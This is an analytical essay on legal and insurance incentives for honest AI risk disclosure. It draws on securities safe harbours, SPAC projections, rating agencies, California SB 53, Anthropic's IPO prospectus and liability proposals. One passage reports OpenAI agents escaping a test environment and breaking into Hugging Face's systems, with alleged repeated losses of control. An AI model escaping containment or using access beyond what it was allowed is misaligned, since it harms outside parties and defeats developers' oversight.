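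*The Substantive Limits of Liability for Inaccurate Predictions* (Beck, 2007) describes how American courts have long found it hard to judge liability for inaccurate business forecasts. The courts' experience shows how companies respond when the legal risk of forecasting changes.

### Company forecasts after 1995

Many American companies used to avoid publishing forecasts for fear of lawsuits, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements Are Given Safe Harbor by Congress*. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects certain statements from lawsuits. FindLaw's *Finding the Harbor* explains the two main ways to qualify. A company can label a statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary language" about what could make it wrong. Without such warnings, the company is still protected unless an investor proves that it knew the statement was misleading.

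A federal appeals court held in *In re Cutera* that sufficient warnings protect a forecast by themselves, so a court need not ask what the company believed. Cooley's *Important 9th Circuit Private Securities Litigation Reform Act Case Decided Today* summarises the case. Horwich (2010), in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, examines whether warnings protect even a forecast that the company knew to be false. Some courts, however, have refused to accept a warning that something might happen when it already had.

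*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer and drug companies. More of them issued earnings and sales forecasts in the year after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, and the increase was larger among companies that had faced a greater risk of being sued. The forecasts apparently became no less accurate.

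Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed the companies in 827 disclosure lawsuits that investors filed between 1996 and 2005. They found no evidence that the companies improved their disclosures afterwards. Instead, the companies gave investors less information, even though the safe harbour was already in force. Part of the drop may have come from the trouble behind the lawsuit, since a business that has become unpredictable is harder to forecast. But the results are also consistent with companies learning from a lawsuit to publish less that investors can hold against them.

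The threat of a lawsuit can also lead a company to disclose bad news, because if it hides the news, it may owe damages to everyone who buys shares in the meantime. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, found that companies gave advance notice of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, but of fewer than 10% of other results. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared companies affected by legal changes with companies that weren't. Affected companies issued more earnings forecasts if they had become easier to sue and fewer if they had become harder to sue.

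These findings are mixed, but the bad-news effect probably depends on having a deadline for disclosure. A company that is about to miss its profit target has to report its profits within weeks, so silence only postpones the loss and adds to the damages. An AI developer that privately suspects a catastrophic risk has no such deadline and may never have to reveal its suspicion, so silence is more likely to benefit the developer than it is to benefit a company with a bad quarter.

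### The projections of companies that merged with SPACs

The 1995 safe harbour excluded forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and companies seldom publish projections in one. A private firm could avoid this exclusion by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that has already raised money on the stock market. The merger makes the firm public without an IPO of its own. Lawyers generally treated the safe harbour as covering such mergers, so the firm could publish projections for years ahead.

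The people who set up a SPAC had a large financial stake in those projections. They typically received about a fifth of its shares for almost nothing, and those shares became worthless if the SPAC did not merge within about two years, so even a poor merger was worth more to them than none.

The projections were often far too high. Lucid, an electric-car maker that merged with a SPAC in 2021, had projected revenue of about $2.2bn for 2022 and $9.9bn for 2024, but its actual revenue was about $0.6bn and $0.8bn. Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, found that only about 35% of the firms met or beat their revenue projections. Many of these firms were young and had hardly any sales, so some large misses were to be expected, but if the firms had honestly published their middle estimates, roughly half would have met or beaten them.

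In January 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, removed the safe harbour from SPAC mergers and required firms to disclose the assumptions behind their projections. A simple comparison of projections before and after the change would show little about its effect, because the market had already collapsed, from 613 new SPACs in 2021 to 31 in 2023.

The safe harbour alone may not explain the inflated SPAC projections, because the same protection had not obviously made ordinary companies' forecasts worse. An established company publishes a forecast every quarter and faces the same investors when it misses, whereas the people behind a SPAC often needed investors to believe them only once. Legal protection seems most dangerous when a forecaster also has a large immediate gain and little reputation to lose, and a developer about to release a powerful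 model may be in that position.

### Rating agencies after the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies gave high ratings to mortgage bonds that failed in the financial crisis, and investors were rarely able to make the agencies compensate them. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made the agencies easier to sue and gave the SEC more power to penalise them.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act. Allowing for the companies' finances and the state of the economy, the agencies gave lower ratings after the Act. They also gave more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Investors reacted less to downgrades than before, which suggests that they learned less from them.

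An invented example shows how ratings can become both stricter and less useful. Of 1,000 companies, 20 will default within a year. An agency gives poor ratings to 100 companies, including 15 that will default, so a poor rating means a 15% chance of default. Fear of lawsuits then leads the agency to give poor ratings to 200 companies, including 16 that will default. It now misses four defaults instead of five, but a poor rating means only an 8% chance of default.

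The agencies had good reason to lean this way, because an investor who loses money on a highly rated bond may sue, while one who misses a good investment because of a harsh rating almost never does. Dimitrov and colleagues found stronger effects in industries where Moody's and S&P faced less competition from Fitch and so had more reputation to protect. But defaults were unusually rare during the recovery, which would produce more false warnings even if the agencies had changed nothing. The researchers tried to rule this out, but they had only one Act and one business cycle to study.

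Some rating agencies could refuse to forecast. Dodd-Frank also exposed them to liability as experts if a bond issuer printed their rating in its prospectus, as some issuers of loan-backed bonds had to do. The agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings, sales of loan-backed bonds stalled, and within days the SEC let issuers leave the ratings out.

If an AI developer could lose in court only for understating a risk, it might do what the rating agencies did and rate every model's risk "high". Its estimates would then be biased upward instead of downward, and they still wouldn't help a regulator decide which model to examine first.

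### California's ban on misleading risk statements

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to publish risk assessments. It also bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

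This test is stricter than the federal safe harbour, because sincerity is not enough. Anthropic, for example, seems to have believed its February weapons rating, so a court applying the test would probably have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have checked the contractors' platforms, where the filters were off, before publishing it. A court can judge that much more easily than it can judge whether "very low" was the right description of the risk.

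The maximum fine of $1m per violation is too small to matter much. A $500bn company would lose far more value from a small fall in its share price, and Anthropic began trading on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the state's Attorney General sue for the fine. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500m, so a smaller developer could break the ban without facing it.

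The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists how legislators weakened it to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10m, added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Losing the audits may matter more than the lower penalty, since even $10m would have been tiny compared with the stakes. Auditors could have found the evidence that the Attorney General would need to prove a statement misleading.

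One reader of *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The finance evidence makes that a reasonable worry. Developers cannot go completely silent, because SB 53 also requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But they can say less in interviews and blog posts, and in the required summaries they can write "low" instead of "1 in 2,000", which is safer in court because nobody could prove it false.

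### Investors, regulators and the first lawsuits

Anthropic could lose much more under securities law now that it has sold shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3bn. People who bought those shares can sue over a material misstatement in the prospectus without proving that Anthropic intended it, and the 1995 safe harbour does not apply. Their damages cannot exceed the offering price, so in theory Anthropic could owe up to about $81.3bn. Real settlements are far smaller, and the largest for investors, over the collapse of the energy company Enron, was about $7.2bn.

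A risk rating is partly an opinion, which is harder to challenge in court than a statement of fact. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it may still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that called a risk "low" without investigating it could therefore be liable even if it believed what it wrote.

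Anthropic protected itself with warnings in its prospectus. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" two months after it rated the misalignment risk "low".

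Both statements could be true, since a low chance of extinction is still a risk of extinction. But the warning would offer much the same legal protection whether the chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so investors cannot tell from it which figure Anthropic believes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) even thinks that the prospectus plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly.

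Anthropic may be able to use the safe harbour for statements it makes after the offering. Its lawyers would have to argue that a risk rating is a forward-looking statement, which Wiggin and Dana explain usually means financial projections and management's plans. Investors who sue over later statements generally also have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is also investigating. Anthropic disclosed an FTC demand for information in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive, but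 it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it seeks an order and can impose heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5bn in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order.

The first lawsuits over loss of control arose from an attack in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A nonprofit sued OpenAI in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The California Attorney General followed in November with a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

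The state's case is mostly about facts, and logs and emails can settle whether OpenAI monitored its tests as it had promised. A forecast that the risk was low would be much harder to challenge, even after the attack. The state also relies on California's general unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1m, but a court may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302m penalty against Johnson & Johnson for about 240,000 communications about pelvic mesh implants.

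Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in one lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings and argues that they are correct. It cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus about how much harm an AI catastrophe could do, and an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The nonprofits are seeking a court order, not money.

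Developers face legal pressure both to disclose risks and to stay quiet about them. Investors can sue over a warning that a company left out, and opponents of the technology can quote the warnings it gave. A vague warning suits the company best, because it covers the risk without giving opponents a figure to quote. Lawyers would prefer an executive to keep a number like Amodei's 25% private.

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they have to prove | Money at stake |
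|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | A materially misleading statement that was unreasonable or in bad faith | Up to $1m per violation |
| California unfair competition law | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors for penalties, others for an order | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Up to $2,500 per violation, with possibly hundreds of thousands of violations |
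| Securities law, for the prospectus | Buyers of the shares | A material misstatement or omission | At most the $81.3bn that Anthropic raised |
| Securities law, for later statements | Investors | A misstatement that the company made knowingly or recklessly | Investors' losses |
| FTC | The agency | A deceptive practice | Usually nothing at first, but possibly billions for breaking an order |

Most of this money would go to the state or to investors. People hurt in a disaster who never owned shares would have to sue over the harm itself, and the developer might be unable to pay.

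### Harm too large for anyone to pay for

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the threat of larger damages does not affect them. Suppose a $1.5 trillion company runs a 0.1% risk each year of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $1.5 billion. Paying $2 billion a year to remove the risk would cost them more than the expected loss it prevented.

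Damages could deter a large developer from risking a billion-dollar accident, but they fail to deter the larger disasters that risk reports are mainly about. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it does more than $1bn of damage, and Anthropic had $131bn on hand before it went public, by Mowshowitz's account. It had also committed to spending roughly $800bn on computing power, though, so the injured might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

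*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which nobody could pay for, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10m accident. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1bn. If a court awarded $10bn in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would pay that $1bn on average.

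Trout objects that this idea would be a new use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. The constitutional objection is serious because the Supreme Court has indicated that such awards should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages, and the award here is 1,000 times. Trout also doubts that courts could estimate the larger risk consistently. If a jury put it at 1 in 10,000, the award would fall to $1bn. Trout adds that developers might hire better lawyers instead of making their models safer.

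### An insurer's money behind the estimate

Mandatory insurance, which AI Frontiers prefers to licensed verification bodies, would give someone other than the developer a reason to estimate the risk carefully. Suppose a developer needs $10bn of cover and tells its insurer that the chance of a full claim is 0.1% a year. If the insurer believes this, it will charge a little over $10m. But if the real chance is 1%, the insurer will lose about $90m a year on average, so it has a reason to investigate. If it charged $100m instead, the developer would save no money by understating the risk.

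An insurer also has some reason not to exaggerate the risk, since a cheaper rival could take its customer. But the insurer that underestimates the risk most is likely to offer the lowest premium and win the contract, which is the winner's curse again. A cautious insurer would add a margin for this. An insurer could also hire outside reviewers, who would then work for a company that loses money if they understate the risk and may lose business if they overstate it. The arrangements in which the developer picks the reviewer all lack this advantage.

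Insurance premiums are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. An insurer whose coverage is capped at $10bn loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10bn or $10 trillion, so it has no reason to estimate how far losses could exceed the cap. Liability insurance also pays only if the developer is legally liable, so a low premium could reflect weak liability law rather than a safe model. And because catastrophes are rare, an insurer can charge too little for decades before finding out.

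The more immediate objection is that insurers do not want to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers filed to exclude AI from policies this year, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Specialist insurers offer AI cover, but only up to $25m to $50m per client. OpenAI has reportedly been able to get only about $300m in total. Most of the exclusions affect businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop it, but they still show that insurers are reluctant to take on AI risk.

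CSIS says the problem arises mainly because insurers can't see which models a client runs, how the client supervises them, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. Insurers also lack data on how often losses occur, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Anthropic similarly warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one of the largest disasters.

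If the law required developers to buy insurance that no insurer would sell, it would amount to a ban on developing such models. If legislators lowered the requirement to what insurers offer, the insurers would have too little at stake to investigate much. With $300m of cover and a 1% annual chance of a full claim, an insurer would expect to pay $3m a year in claims, so it could hardly spend $2m on a review.

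The history of insurance gives mixed evidence on whether insurers would learn to judge the risk. American fire insurers founded the body that writes many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers paid for crash tests that have influenced vehicle design. Cyber insurance, however, took about 20 years to mature. Cyber insurers priced the risk but did little to reduce it, and CSIS argues that they still did not develop a good way to verify clients' security.

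CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed bodies to verify developers' controls, and government cover for losses too large for private insurers. The first two would help insurers assess the risks they are insuring. Government cover would make more insurers willing to sell policies, but they would have no money at stake in losses above the level where it began.

### Setting the fee by survey

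Trout would have the government insure developers directly and charge a mandatory fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a regular survey of experts would supply the probabilities. If the agency estimated the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion and the experts put its probability at 1 in 10,000 for a particular run, the fee for that risk would be $100m. A developer that convinced the experts it had halved the risk would save $50m on its next run.

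The developer pays the fee before any disaster, so the fee affects its behaviour even if the developer could never pay for the harm. This incentive depends on the accuracy of the survey, not on the government's ability to compensate victims, which Trout acknowledges it could not do after human extinction.

Trout would reward the respondents with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for surprisingly common answers. Developers would take part because they know things that outsiders do not, and they could describe what their secrets imply for the risk without revealing them. But they would also want lower fees, so Trout suggests either making the rewards much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

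Ignoring those answers removes the reason to understate, but it also discards what the developer knows about its own model, which is the information the survey most needs. A developer's answers would still affect its rivals' fees, so it would gain by exaggerating the risks of their models. Trout notes this effect and counts it as a defence against developers who agree to understate together. But the developer would still have an outside stake in high estimates for its rivals, and independent experts would have to outnumber the developers by enough to outweigh the resulting bias.

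The survey would also have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants have paid for government indemnity, because the fees depended on a plant's maximum power and gave its operators no reason to run it more safely. Trout's sample question is about the risk from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If fees depended only on answers to such questions, two developers training equally large models would pay the same whatever their safeguards. More specific questions would solve this, but fewer independent experts could answer them, and those experts would need the same access to the developers' systems that outside reviewers need.

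Some of the money would return to the industry. Developers would choose safety projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions, giving more to projects with many backers. That would make the fees easier for developers to accept, though they might still lobby. The agency's valuation of each disaster would be an obvious target, because halving it would halve every developer's fee without anyone having to mislead the survey.
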